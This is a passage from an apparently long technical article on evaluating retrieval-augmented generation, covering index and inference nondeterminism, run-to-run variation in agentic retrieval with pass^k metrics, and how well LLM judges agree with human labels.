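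The index is a more plausible source of variation, but Wang and Tallent found none in their tests. Comparing a question with every vector is slow in a large collection, so many systems use approximate search. A common method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours in a graph, and the search follows the links towards the question's vector. The search can miss a close match, and building the graph involves random choices, so two builds from the same vectors could return different documents. Wang and Tallent built HNSW and several other kinds of index five times from the same vectors and ran the same queries each time. Every build returned the same documents in the same order, including when they moved the search to a GPU or spread the index over four machines.

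They conclude that approximate search is not a major source of run-to-run randomness, which is right for their conditions, including a fixed seed and thread count. Manohar, Dhulipala and colleagues (2023), in *ParlayANN*, explain why an ordinary build may behave differently. Many threads insert vectors into the graph at once, each locking the part it is changing. The order in which they get the locks varies, so two builds from the same data can produce different graphs. Insertion order can also affect accuracy. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), shuffling the order raised the accuracy of a widely used HNSW library by about two percentage points on one dataset and by 0.1 on another.

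So the risk comes from rebuilding the index, since the same search on an existing graph should return the same chunks. If a shop rebuilds its index every night, the refund chunk could drop out of the top five even though nobody edited a page. For a few thousand help pages, exact search is usually fast enough and removes the problem.

### Adding documents to the index

Wang and Tallent also tested the effect of adding documents to the collection. They indexed about 7,920 documents, saved the top 50 results for 100 queries, added about 1,980 more documents without rebuilding the index, and ran the queries again. Three kinds of approximate index still returned 79% to 81% of the old results. The remaining results stayed in exactly the same order, which Wang and Tallent present as their most striking finding.

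Exact search would probably have given the same numbers. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection (1,980 of 9,900). If they were as relevant as the old ones on average, they would take 20% of the top 50, and 80% of the old results would remain. If each of the 50 places has an independent 20% chance of going to a new document, overlap across 100 queries should range from about 66% to 94%, which is close to the 64% to 92% observed for the HNSW index. The stable order is also expected, because adding a document doesn't change the distance between a question and an old document.

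Wang and Tallent did not include exact search in this test, so the results are not evidence that approximate indexes are unstable. They do show how much a growing collection can disrupt a test that expects particular chunks. If the system retrieves five chunks per question and the collection grows by a quarter, all five original chunks would still be retrieved for only a third of questions (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The shop often wants this change, since a new refund page should replace the old one in the results.

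If the embeddings, the index and the order of steps are all fixed, nothing should vary before the model starts writing. This helps in interpreting a small stability study from June 2026, *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026), which ran four configurations on 500 questions with three seeds each. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, had a standard deviation of 0.009 to 0.011 between seeds.

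The seed controlled only the noise that Muthyam added on purpose, by replacing each retrieved chunk with a random one 20% of the time. The search was exact and the model always took its most probable token, so the result measures how much this added noise moves the average, not how much the system varies naturally. The average moves very little because the changes in individual scores mostly cancel out across 500 questions. If the questions vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.009 in the average corresponds to about 0.2 for a typical single question, on a scale from 0 to 1.

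### An agent's searches: 739 questions, ten runs each

In agentic RAG, the tokens the model generates also determine what the system searches for. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a single different token can change the search query, which changes the retrieved text and therefore the prompt for every later step.

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Adobe researchers Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) measured the effect in a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation. They ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings. Each question had one documentation page known to answer it, and a run counted as a hit if the system retrieved that page. The hit rate over all 7,390 runs was 61.5%. At least one run was a hit for 69.4% of questions (the any-run rate), and all ten were hits for 50.9% (the every-run rate).

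The gap between these rates says a lot about how the failures are distributed. Suppose every question had the same 61.5% chance of a hit on each run. Then under 1% of questions would succeed in all ten runs (0.615¹⁰ = 0.008), and practically every question would succeed at least once. The reported rates look nothing like that. The question counts below follow from the percentages:

| Result over ten runs | If every question had a 61.5% chance | Observed |
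|---|---|---|
| Hit in all ten | 0.8% (6 questions) | 50.9% (376 questions) |
| Hit in some | 99.2% (733 questions) | 18.5% (137 questions) |
| Hit in none | under 0.01% (0 questions) | 30.6% (226 questions) |

About half the questions succeeded in all ten runs, nearly a third succeeded in none, and fewer than a fifth were unstable, succeeding in about 57% of their runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a perfect record doesn't prove a success probability of one, and a question with a 95% chance of success per run would still pass all ten runs 60% of the time.

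Running the 226 failed questions again would waste money, because the fault probably lies in the documents, the search or the choice of reference page. Repetition is informative for the 137 unstable questions. Because only those 137 are unstable, a single pass through the whole question set gives a fairly steady overall hit rate, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points due to chance. However, a single pass cannot show which of its successes would happen again.

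### Any-run, every-run and pass^k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a general form of the every-run rate. They built a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and defined pass^k as the probability that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the unbiased estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

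where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If the shop's system answers the refund question correctly in eight runs out of ten, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same question, the estimate of pass@3 is 1, because any three runs must include a success when only two of the ten failed.

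In these terms, the Adobe study's rates are 69.4% (pass@10), 61.5% (pass^1) and 50.9% (pass^10). As *k* grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall, so neither figure is much use without its *k*.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that if runs are independent, pass^k for a single task is pass^1 raised to the power *k*. This formula does not hold for averages over tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in Yao and colleagues' benchmark. The formula would give a pass^8 of 0.61^8, or about 2%, but the measured figure was about 25% because some tasks nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail, as in the Adobe data.

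The right measure depends on how the system is used. Pass@k suits a programmer who generates ten solutions and has unit tests to pick out a working one. The shop's customers each see only one answer, so pass^1 is more useful there because it gives the share of customers who get a good answer. The every-run rate matters if inconsistency is itself a failure, for instance when two customers compare what support told them about refunds.

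### Where two runs part ways

Gupta and colleagues also compared the ten answers to each question in pairs, which made 45 pairs per question and 33,255 in total. They scored each pair with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words' meanings. BLEU averaged 0.49 and BERTScore 0.90. They conclude that repeated answers usually keep their meaning but change their wording, which makes exact-match comparisons between runs unreliable.

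The conclusion about exact matching is safe. The 0.90 is harder to interpret because BERTScore often gives high values even to unrelated sentences, and the paper reports no baseline scores for answers to different questions. An LLM judge, a more direct measure, found that 8,092 pairs (24%) did not convey the same answer. If the judge is right, two users who ask this system the same question have about a one in four chance of getting answers that differ in substance.

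For each of these pairs, Gupta and colleagues compared the two runs' logs to find the first step at which they differed. They checked the tools and document collections each run had loaded, the number of searches at each step, the wording of the queries and the text of the model's reasoning. They counted two sets of queries as different if the worst-matched pair of queries had a similarity, based on shared words, below 0.40. The threshold for reasoning was 0.45. If they found no earlier difference, they attributed the divergence to generation.

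| First difference between the runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: different tools or document collections | 476 | 5.9% |
| Retrieval, all kinds | 3,555 | 43.9% |
| – number of parallel searches, first round | 1,623 | 20.1% |
| – content of queries, first round | 439 | 5.4% |
| – number, tool or content of searches, second round | 670 | 8.3% |
| – small wording differences spread over the run | 823 | 10.2% |
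| Reasoning text | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 990 | 12.2% |
| Generation: same searches, different answer | 1,454 | 18.0% |
| Miscellaneous | 243 | 3.0% |

The largest single source of variation is the number of searches the agent launched at the start. When asked about admin and usage reporting in one product, the agent launched four searches in one run and three in another. In a different example, it searched the documentation in one run and answered without looking anything up in another. Gupta and colleagues suggest fixing such decisions in advance, for example by always launching the same number of searches for the same question, but they have not tested whether this helps.

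The table shows where runs first differed, but not why their answers differed. It doesn't include a comparison with the 25,163 pairs whose answers matched. If the number of searches also varied in a fifth of those pairs, that variation may have little to do with whether answers differ. Some of the shares also depend on the similarity limits, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Leaving out the pairs with small wording differences would lower retrieval's share from 44% to 34%.

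Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, compare runs that used the same sources with runs that didn't, a comparison the Adobe study lacks. They sent 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, a service that searches Reddit posts and writes a summary, three times each with about five hours between repeats. For questions from large communities, 42% of pairs of runs used exactly the same posts, and 90% of those pairs had nearly identical text. Of the 8,657 pairs that used different posts, only one had nearly identical text. The pattern was similar for smaller communities, where 25% of pairs used the same posts and 75% of those had nearly identical text.

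Goyal and colleagues conclude that essentially all the variation originates in retrieval. They believe the service generates a new answer for each request, but they couldn't see how it works, and stored answers would produce much the same pattern because each would come with its original sources. New posts and votes may also have changed some results during the five hours. Even so, retrieval now appears to be the largest source of variation in two quite different systems, and a team that tests only the final prompt would miss that variation.

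Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, adds that variation between runs depends heavily on the model. Four models from 2024 and 2025 each answered 200 questions ten times, using a simple agent that searched ten fixed paragraphs. Depending on the model, the ten runs produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. Llama 3.1 70B's runs had diverged by the second step on half the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

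A developer can locate the source of variation more directly than any of these studies did. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the context and replaying it. Suppose the shop runs the refund question ten times, then generates ten more answers from the context retrieved in one of those runs. Any variation among the second ten answers comes from generation.

### Contradictory answers and the price of an agent

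Differences in generation account for only 18% of the divergent pairs, but they include some of the worst. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o classify these 1,454 pairs. In 840, one answer was more complete than the other, 429 were ambiguous, and 185 contained contradictory claims. When the system was asked what a development sandbox is, it added in one run that production sandboxes "cannot be reset" and in another that they can be, with caution.

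The 185 pairs are 0.6% of all pairs, but this figure is hard to turn into a rate for users. One question whose runs split five against five yields 25 contradictory pairs, so eight such questions could account for all 185. But Gupta and colleagues looked for contradictions only among the generation pairs, and the other 6,638 pairs may well contain more. They write that the contradictions arose with no difference in the retrieval log. However, their method compared only the searches, not the returned pages, and treated queries as equivalent if they were more than 85% similar, so some of these runs may have read different text.

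They also compared the agent with a simpler system that searches once and then answers. GPT-4o judged the answers from both:

| Measure | Single search | Agentic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval hit rate | 61.8% | 61.5% | −0.3 |
| Correct claims | 82.8% | 80.9% | −1.9 |
| Faithfulness (groundedness) | 95.7% | 82.9% | −12.8 |
| Comprehensiveness | 74.4% | 97.0% | +22.6 |

The agent found the right page no more often. Its answers covered much more of the question, but more of their claims lacked support in the retrieved documents. In 90% of the runs where it found the reference page, it kept searching afterwards. Averaging the four rows would give the agent the better score and hide its loss of faithfulness. For a shop's refund policy, that loss might be the deciding factor.

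Although their study is mainly about instability between runs, Gupta and colleagues report no any-run or every-run rate for the single-search system, so readers can't tell from their data how much of the instability the agent adds.

Other limitations affect all these results. The hit rate counts only one page as the right source, although other pages may contain the answer, and the higher share of correct claims suggests that they often do. Nobody checked the judge against human ratings. Ten runs are too few to measure rare failures, and the study covers one system in one setting. The split between stable and unstable questions probably appears in other systems too, since Yao and colleagues found something similar, but the 18.5% figure may not hold elsewhere.

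### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

For each possible next token *i*, a language model computes a score *zᵢ*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* ∝ exp(*zᵢ* / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at zero the software simply takes that token. With no random draw left, the same prompt ought to give the same answer.

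A model may not behave the same way on every run, even at temperature zero. Mehta ran 20 questions five times each at that setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same path every time, but GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different paths per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Settings can also be misleading. At temperature 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated itself in over 99% of runs because the provider's interface did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

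Horace He explained the main reason for this variation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025). His explanation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from sums of thousands of numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different scores.

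He shows that parallel hardware is mostly not the cause of the variation. Many engineers used to blame it because they thought that thousands of processor cores finished in an unpredictable order and that this changed the sums. But repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, and the calculations a model needs to produce text rarely depend on which core finishes first.

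The order of the sums depends on the batch size. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and for speed it splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. The shop's refund question might share a batch with three other requests at night and sixty at noon. The number of other requests affects the rounding, though their content doesn't affect the answer. If "delivery" and "purchase" have almost equal scores as the next word, the rounding can determine which one the customer reads. The server is deterministic in the sense that an identical batch gives identical results, but the output looks random to users because they can't see or control the rest of the batch.

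To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The experiment used a single prompt with long answers. Rounding is much less likely to change a one-sentence refund answer, but it has many chances to change the output of an agent that writes several queries and a page of reasoning.

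The fix was to rewrite the three operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels (a kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU), all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, a first version of the fix took 55, and an improved version took 42.

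SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for serving models, quickly adopted the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang did so. But in a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. This may be why deterministic serving is, in the paper's words, "largely confined to debugging and verification". Newer designs such as *CoRun* (2026) try to reduce the slowdown by controlling how the server schedules requests.

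Besides batch size, the number and type of GPUs also change a model's output at temperature zero, especially for models that write out long reasoning, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to cover the whole serving system, since good kernels can't make outputs repeatable if the scheduler or the cache gives them different inputs.

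*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that caching can change a model's output. Servers often save their calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. This is common with agents, which resend their whole history at every step. The experiment ran 80 agent tasks at temperature zero, one request at a time, so batch size could not vary. With reuse turned off, every run repeated exactly, down to the probability of each token. Turning it on changed the course of 37% of tasks for one model at 16-bit precision, and 83% when the same model used compressed 4-bit weights. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. Mehta had assumed that a provider's prompt cache affects only speed.

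Most of this is out of reach for the shop's developer, because teams that call a provider's model generally can't install the kernels or turn off the cache. Teams that run their own model can do both and get exact repetition, which makes debugging much easier. Setting the temperature to zero is still worth trying, since in Mehta's small test all four models took fewer paths at zero than at 0.7 and none lost more than two points of accuracy. Even at zero, the tests have to allow for more than one output.

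### Consistent answers that are wrong

Results that repeat exactly can also be wrong every time. In the Adobe study, the system never retrieved the right page for 226 questions and always retrieved it for 376, so the hit rate was equally stable for both groups.

Agreement between runs is still useful evidence of accuracy. Mehta found accuracy of 82–87% on questions where an agent took at most two different paths in ten runs, and 41–65% where it took four or more. Part of the gap arises because hard questions cause both more errors and more varied paths. Controlling for question difficulty weakened the link between consistency and accuracy in all four models, and eliminated it for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

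A system could answer only when three runs agree. This raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88% for three of the four models, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions, at three times the cost. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by about one point. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because an agent that starts with the wrong search tends to repeat the mistake in other runs.

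Between 5.5% and 10% of questions had answers that were consistent and wrong, and these made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25% of Llama's. The most stable model's mistakes were therefore the hardest to catch by repetition. The scoring exaggerates this somewhat, because on the hardest questions about 30% of the answers marked consistent and wrong were correct in substance and failed on wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The others were real errors, and finding them takes a reference answer or a person who knows the subject. *GraphACM* (2026), which proposes its own measure of agents' consistency, warns against using such a score alone to authorise any action with serious consequences.

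## Comparisons of automatic scores with human labels

The most direct way to check an LLM judge is to compare its scores with human labels. People label a sample of answers, for example as supported or unsupported by the retrieved context. The judge scores the same sample, and the experimenter computes how closely the two agree. If they agree well, a team can use the judge to score thousands of answers that nobody has time to read, provided that the human labels are correct and the other answers resemble the sample.

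Es and colleagues compared Ragas scores with human labels in 2023, using GPT-3.5 as the judge. They had ChatGPT answer questions about 50 Wikipedia pages twice, once with the page in its prompt and once without it. Two annotators then chose the more faithful answer in each pair. Ragas gave the higher score to the answer they chose in 95% of pairs. In similar tests, agreement was 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance.

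The 95% agreement was on an easy task, since an answer written from memory usually differs from the page in many places. A RAG system typically makes one false claim in an otherwise sound answer, which is harder to detect. Later studies mostly had the judge classify single answers or claims, and agreement was considerably lower.

### What the agreement figures mean

Raw agreement, the share of items that both sides label the same way, is misleading when most answers are good. Suppose the shop's staff label 100 answers and find ten that the help pages don't support. A judge that approves everything agrees with the staff on 90% of answers without finding any errors. A second judge that flags five answers, three of them correctly, is more useful, but its agreement is only one point higher, at 91%.

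Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if both sides handed out their labels at random, each at its own usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the judge that approves everything, *p*ₑ is 0.90 and kappa is 0. For the second judge, *p*ₑ is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.86) / 0.14 = 0.36.

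AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the judge gives a numerical score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a pass mark, so a judge with a good AUROC can still misclassify many answers if the team sets the pass mark badly.

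Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores constant differences, so if a judge scores every answer 0.2 higher than people do, the correlation is still perfect.

Rehman and colleagues report a real case of high raw agreement with low kappa. Two annotators checked the team's R version of Ragas on 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with them on 90–93% of faithfulness verdicts, but kappa ranged from −0.01 to 0.30. Kappa was lowest for the policy brief, where raw agreement was highest. Those figures are consistent with each annotator flagging about 11 of the 175 statements as unsupported and the judge flagging only one, which the annotators had accepted.

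Rehman and colleagues call this agreement very strong. They also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.89–0.93, a coefficient that stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates. "Very strong" fairly describes the judge's overall accuracy, but people use a faithfulness metric to find unsupported statements, and the judge missed nearly all of those the annotators found. The annotators reached kappas of 0.60–0.75 with each other on the same statements, so the task was possible. The judge did better on contextual precision, where relevant and irrelevant chunks were both common, with kappas of 0.59–0.72.

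### Two judges on twelve datasets

Protom Group, an Italian IT consultancy, assesses RAG systems for its clients and needed to know whether it could trust its automatic judges. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) tested two of them on the same 1,200 answers from RAGBench, a public collection of 100,000 RAG answers from 12 datasets. The sample included 100 answers from each dataset, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers where possible.

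The cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of 0.603 (95% confidence interval 0.570–0.634), which means it would score a good answer higher than a bad one only about 60% of the time. The more expensive judge, GPT-4o, reached 0.783 (0.756–0.807). Changing the pass mark did not fix the cheaper judge's poor performance. Nothing in its output suggested a problem, since it returned correctly formatted scores with plausible explanations every time.

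GPT-4o's results also varied widely by subject. The table shows its results on seven of the 12 datasets. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares pass or fail verdicts with the labels; a score of 0 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Subject | AUROC | MCC at a pass mark of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | Experts' questions | 0.883 | 0.572 |
| MS MARCO | Web search questions | 0.859 | 0.618 |
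| TechQA | Technical support | 0.802 | 0.393 |
| DelucionQA | A car manual | 0.800 | 0.166 |
| PubMedQA | Medical research | 0.665 | 0.311 |
| eManual | Electronics manuals | 0.630 | 0.040 |
| CUAD | Legal contracts | 0.620 | 0.199 |

With only 100 answers per dataset, the AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.11 for contracts and ±0.07 for experts' questions. GPT-4o was therefore clearly worse on contracts than on experts' questions, but the order of the bottom three could be due to chance. The pass mark also needs attention, because the judge separated good answers from bad about equally well on TechQA and DelucionQA, yet a pass mark of 0.8 suited one much better than the other.

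Language models, not people, wrote RAGBench's labels, though RAGBench calibrated those models against human annotations. GPT-4o's AUROC is too high if it makes the same mistakes as those models, and too low if the labels are wrong in other ways. The gap between the two judges' AUROCs is less affected by label errors than either figure alone, because both judges were scored against the same labels.

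Both judges are also old, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 nano from early 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. RAGBench reported still older results for Ragas with a GPT-3.5 judge, whose AUROC averaged 0.60 across the 12 datasets and ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. It also reported an average of 0.79 for DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on RAGBench's own training data. That is about the same as GPT-4o's 0.77, though the two tests used different samples. A small model trained for the task can evidently match a much larger general one, at least on the kind of data it was trained on.

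### Newer judges

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for groundedness and for correctness. The judge used the same scale, with three worked examples in its prompt. The paper measured agreement between the judge and the median of the three raters with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.40 for groundedness, on the 39 questions that reached the search step, and 0.14 for correctness.

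The average scores hid most of the disagreement between the human raters and the automatic judge. Mean groundedness was 1.63 from the raters and 1.67 from the judge, but the two differed on 11 of the 39 answers. On correctness, they differed on 25 of 43, and the judge gave higher scores overall.

The raters then scored a second version of the chatbot, which ran the same model at full numerical precision instead of compressed. Kappa rose to 0.46 for correctness but barely changed for groundedness, at 0.39. Farinas and colleagues suggest that the judge agrees with people more when the answers are better. Two versions are too few to establish this, and a kappa estimated from about 40 answers can easily be off by 0.2.

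When errors are rare, most of the errors an automatic judge flags can be false alarms, even if the judge is usually right. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes an evaluation of reports written from documents in several languages. The organisers needed 25,032 labels on whether a cited document supports a sentence, and GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 of them. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. If "balanced" means half supported and half not, the model was right about 81% of the time on both kinds.

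Suppose the shop uses a judge this good on 100 sentences, ten of which are unsupported. It would catch about eight of the ten and also flag about 17 of the 90 supported ones, so about two out of three alarms would be false. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor predictor of how much time the shop's staff would waste on false alarms.

Strong judges can also disagree with each other. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, compared hundreds of RAG configurations using Ragas with GPT-5.1 as the judge. When they had Claude Opus 4.7 score 220 examples with the same instructions, the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.44, with a kappa of 0.35. They conclude that the exact scores depend on the judge but the broad trends hold.

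### How far people disagree

A comparison with human labels is only as reliable as the labels. The largest body of evidence on this comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained assessors on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. Both the assessors and GPT-4o checked only the first passage cited in each sentence of an answer, and decided whether it supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all.

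On 22 of the questions, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts:

| Label | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 (41%) | 3,110 (46%) |
| Partial support | 1,652 (25%) | 2,421 (36%) |
| No support | 2,338 (35%) | 1,211 (18%) |

GPT-4o and the human assessors gave the same label 56% of the time. Given how often each used each label, they would agree 34% of the time by chance, so kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o was also much more lenient, labeling about half as many sentences unsupported as the assessors did. Even if the assessors agreed with every one of those labels, GPT-4o would have missed 48% of the sentences they considered unsupported.

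On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have made them more accurate or may have swayed them, and the questions were also different. Teams often save time by having people correct a model's labels, but the corrected labels are poor evidence that the same model is a good judge.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person independently label 537 of the pairs. This person's kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original assessors. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The agreement scores do suggest that many of GPT-4o's apparent errors were the assessors' errors, but 0.27 is also low, and one more person's labels cannot settle who was right. The study was about disagreements, so these pairs were probably harder than average.

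In one such disagreement, the assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support" for a sentence about the singer Taylor Swift. The sentence stated that she became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source who calls her "way less naive" after a break-up. Both labels are defensible because the passage supports part of the sentence but doesn't mention later choices.

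Raters agree more when the question is narrower. Rehman and colleagues' annotators, whose agreement was 0.60–0.75, judged short single statements and had written rules for borderline cases. In Farinas and colleagues' study, the average kappa between two raters was 0.87 for groundedness and 0.60 for correctness, where raters often disagreed over whether to give a score of 1 or 2. Raters can check whether a page contains a claim by reading carefully, but they also need to know the policy to judge whether an answer is correct and complete.

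Agreement can fall from one round to the next. Farinas and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure like kappa that works for any number of raters. For groundedness, alpha was 0.89 on the first version of the chatbot and 0.66 on the second, with the same questions and rating procedure.

TREC has since tried to make its relevance judgments more concrete. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers split each long question into smaller ones. Assessors then grade a passage by how many of these it answers, and four or more earn the top grade. This leaves less to personal judgment than rating the passage's relevance to the whole question, although assessors still have to decide what counts as an answer.

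### Partly covered questions

Customers often ask about several things at once, and the help pages may cover only some of them. A good answer then gives the available information and admits that the rest is missing. The pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026) tested this by giving models three-part questions about visas, university admissions and software tools, along with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts.

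Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand and found an unsupported claim in 15 of them. Ragas, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, scored all 20 below 1, including the five without unsupported claims. No pass mark could separate the two groups. Ragas counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the material and sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims.

Ragas scored all 20 responses below 1. If that counts as failure, it agreed with Mohammadi on 75% of them, but only because Mohammadi had labelled 75% bad. Kappa is 0, meaning the agreement is no better than chance. A judge with a prompt written for this task agreed with Mohammadi on 19 of the 20. Ragas measures whether a response stays within its context. Mohammadi considers it the wrong metric when the right response is to withhold an answer, but doesn't regard the result as a flaw in Ragas. The sample is tiny, and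 Mohammadi both labelled it alone and wrote the judge's prompt. Still, a shop whose chatbot often has to say it lacks information should check how its metric scores such answers before using it to compare prompts.

Judges can also err in the opposite direction, by passing unfaithful answers. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) reports that Ragas, with a pass mark of 0.7, flagged only 36.8% of 400 answers that experts had confirmed as faithfulness violations. Guo doesn't describe how the 400 answers were selected in the account of the test, and the selection could explain much of the result. About 29% of the misses were "selective emphasis", where the answer stresses some retrieved facts and plays down others. A metric that checks claims one at a time would pass such an answer, since every claim in it can be supported.

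Another 38% of the misses were answers that the model drew from its training instead of the context. Guo's table of failure types lists these as outside the scope of current metrics, although Ragas should in principle catch any claim that the context doesn't support. The same table gives a 71.4% detection rate for faithfulness violations with Ragas and two other tools. Because the chapter reports both 36.8% and 71.4%, neither figure is a safe estimate of what Ragas would catch in another team's system. A test made up entirely of violations also cannot measure false alarms, which were the main problem in Mohammadi's pilot.

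### Comparing similar systems

Many teams only need to know which of two versions is better, and scores from a judge that is equally lenient with both can still show this. Automatic scores agree with human labels more closely for whole systems than for single answers. Thakur and colleagues ranked the 45 TREC systems by the assessors' labels and again by GPT-4o's. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was above 0.79. Levy and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the faithfulness scores but not the order of their four main configurations.

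A tau of 0.79 means that the two rankings disagree on about one pair in ten, or roughly 100 of the 990 pairs of 45 systems. Most of these pairs probably have similar scores. A developer choosing between two versions of one prompt is nearly always comparing systems with similar scores, so a high overall tau gives limited assurance that the automatic scores will rank the two versions as human labels would.

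In Mohammadi's pilot, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku handled 54% of question parts correctly under the default prompt and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%, a difference of 10 points (95% interval 1 to 19). When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, Haiku's score fell to 30% and Llama's to 32%, which removed Haiku's lead. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but Sonnet also found many more added claims in Llama's answers, so Haiku's general leniency as a judge explains much of the change.

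The judge in Farinas and colleagues' study had a different weakness. The human raters' average correctness score rose from 1.24 for the compressed model to 1.43 for the full-precision one, while the judge's rose only from 1.44 to about 1.48. A university relying on the judge would have concluded that compression barely affected correctness, although its own raters had seen a clear loss. The judge overrated the compressed model more than the full-precision one, so its errors didn't cancel out when the two were compared.

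### Stronger judges, juries and local validation

Using a better model as the judge made a large difference in the Protom test, but a newer or larger model is not always a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges from two model families on four datasets. Between neighbouring models in each family, the only reliable gains were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up, on two of the datasets. Four successive releases of MiniMax showed no reliable gain.

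Only one of their datasets, 200 items derived from TechQA, resembles RAG evaluation. On this dataset, the smallest Qwen3 model matched the human label on 60% of items and the largest on 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.62 with the human labels, compared with 0.56 between people. Once a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, it is hard to tell from those labels whether another model is better.

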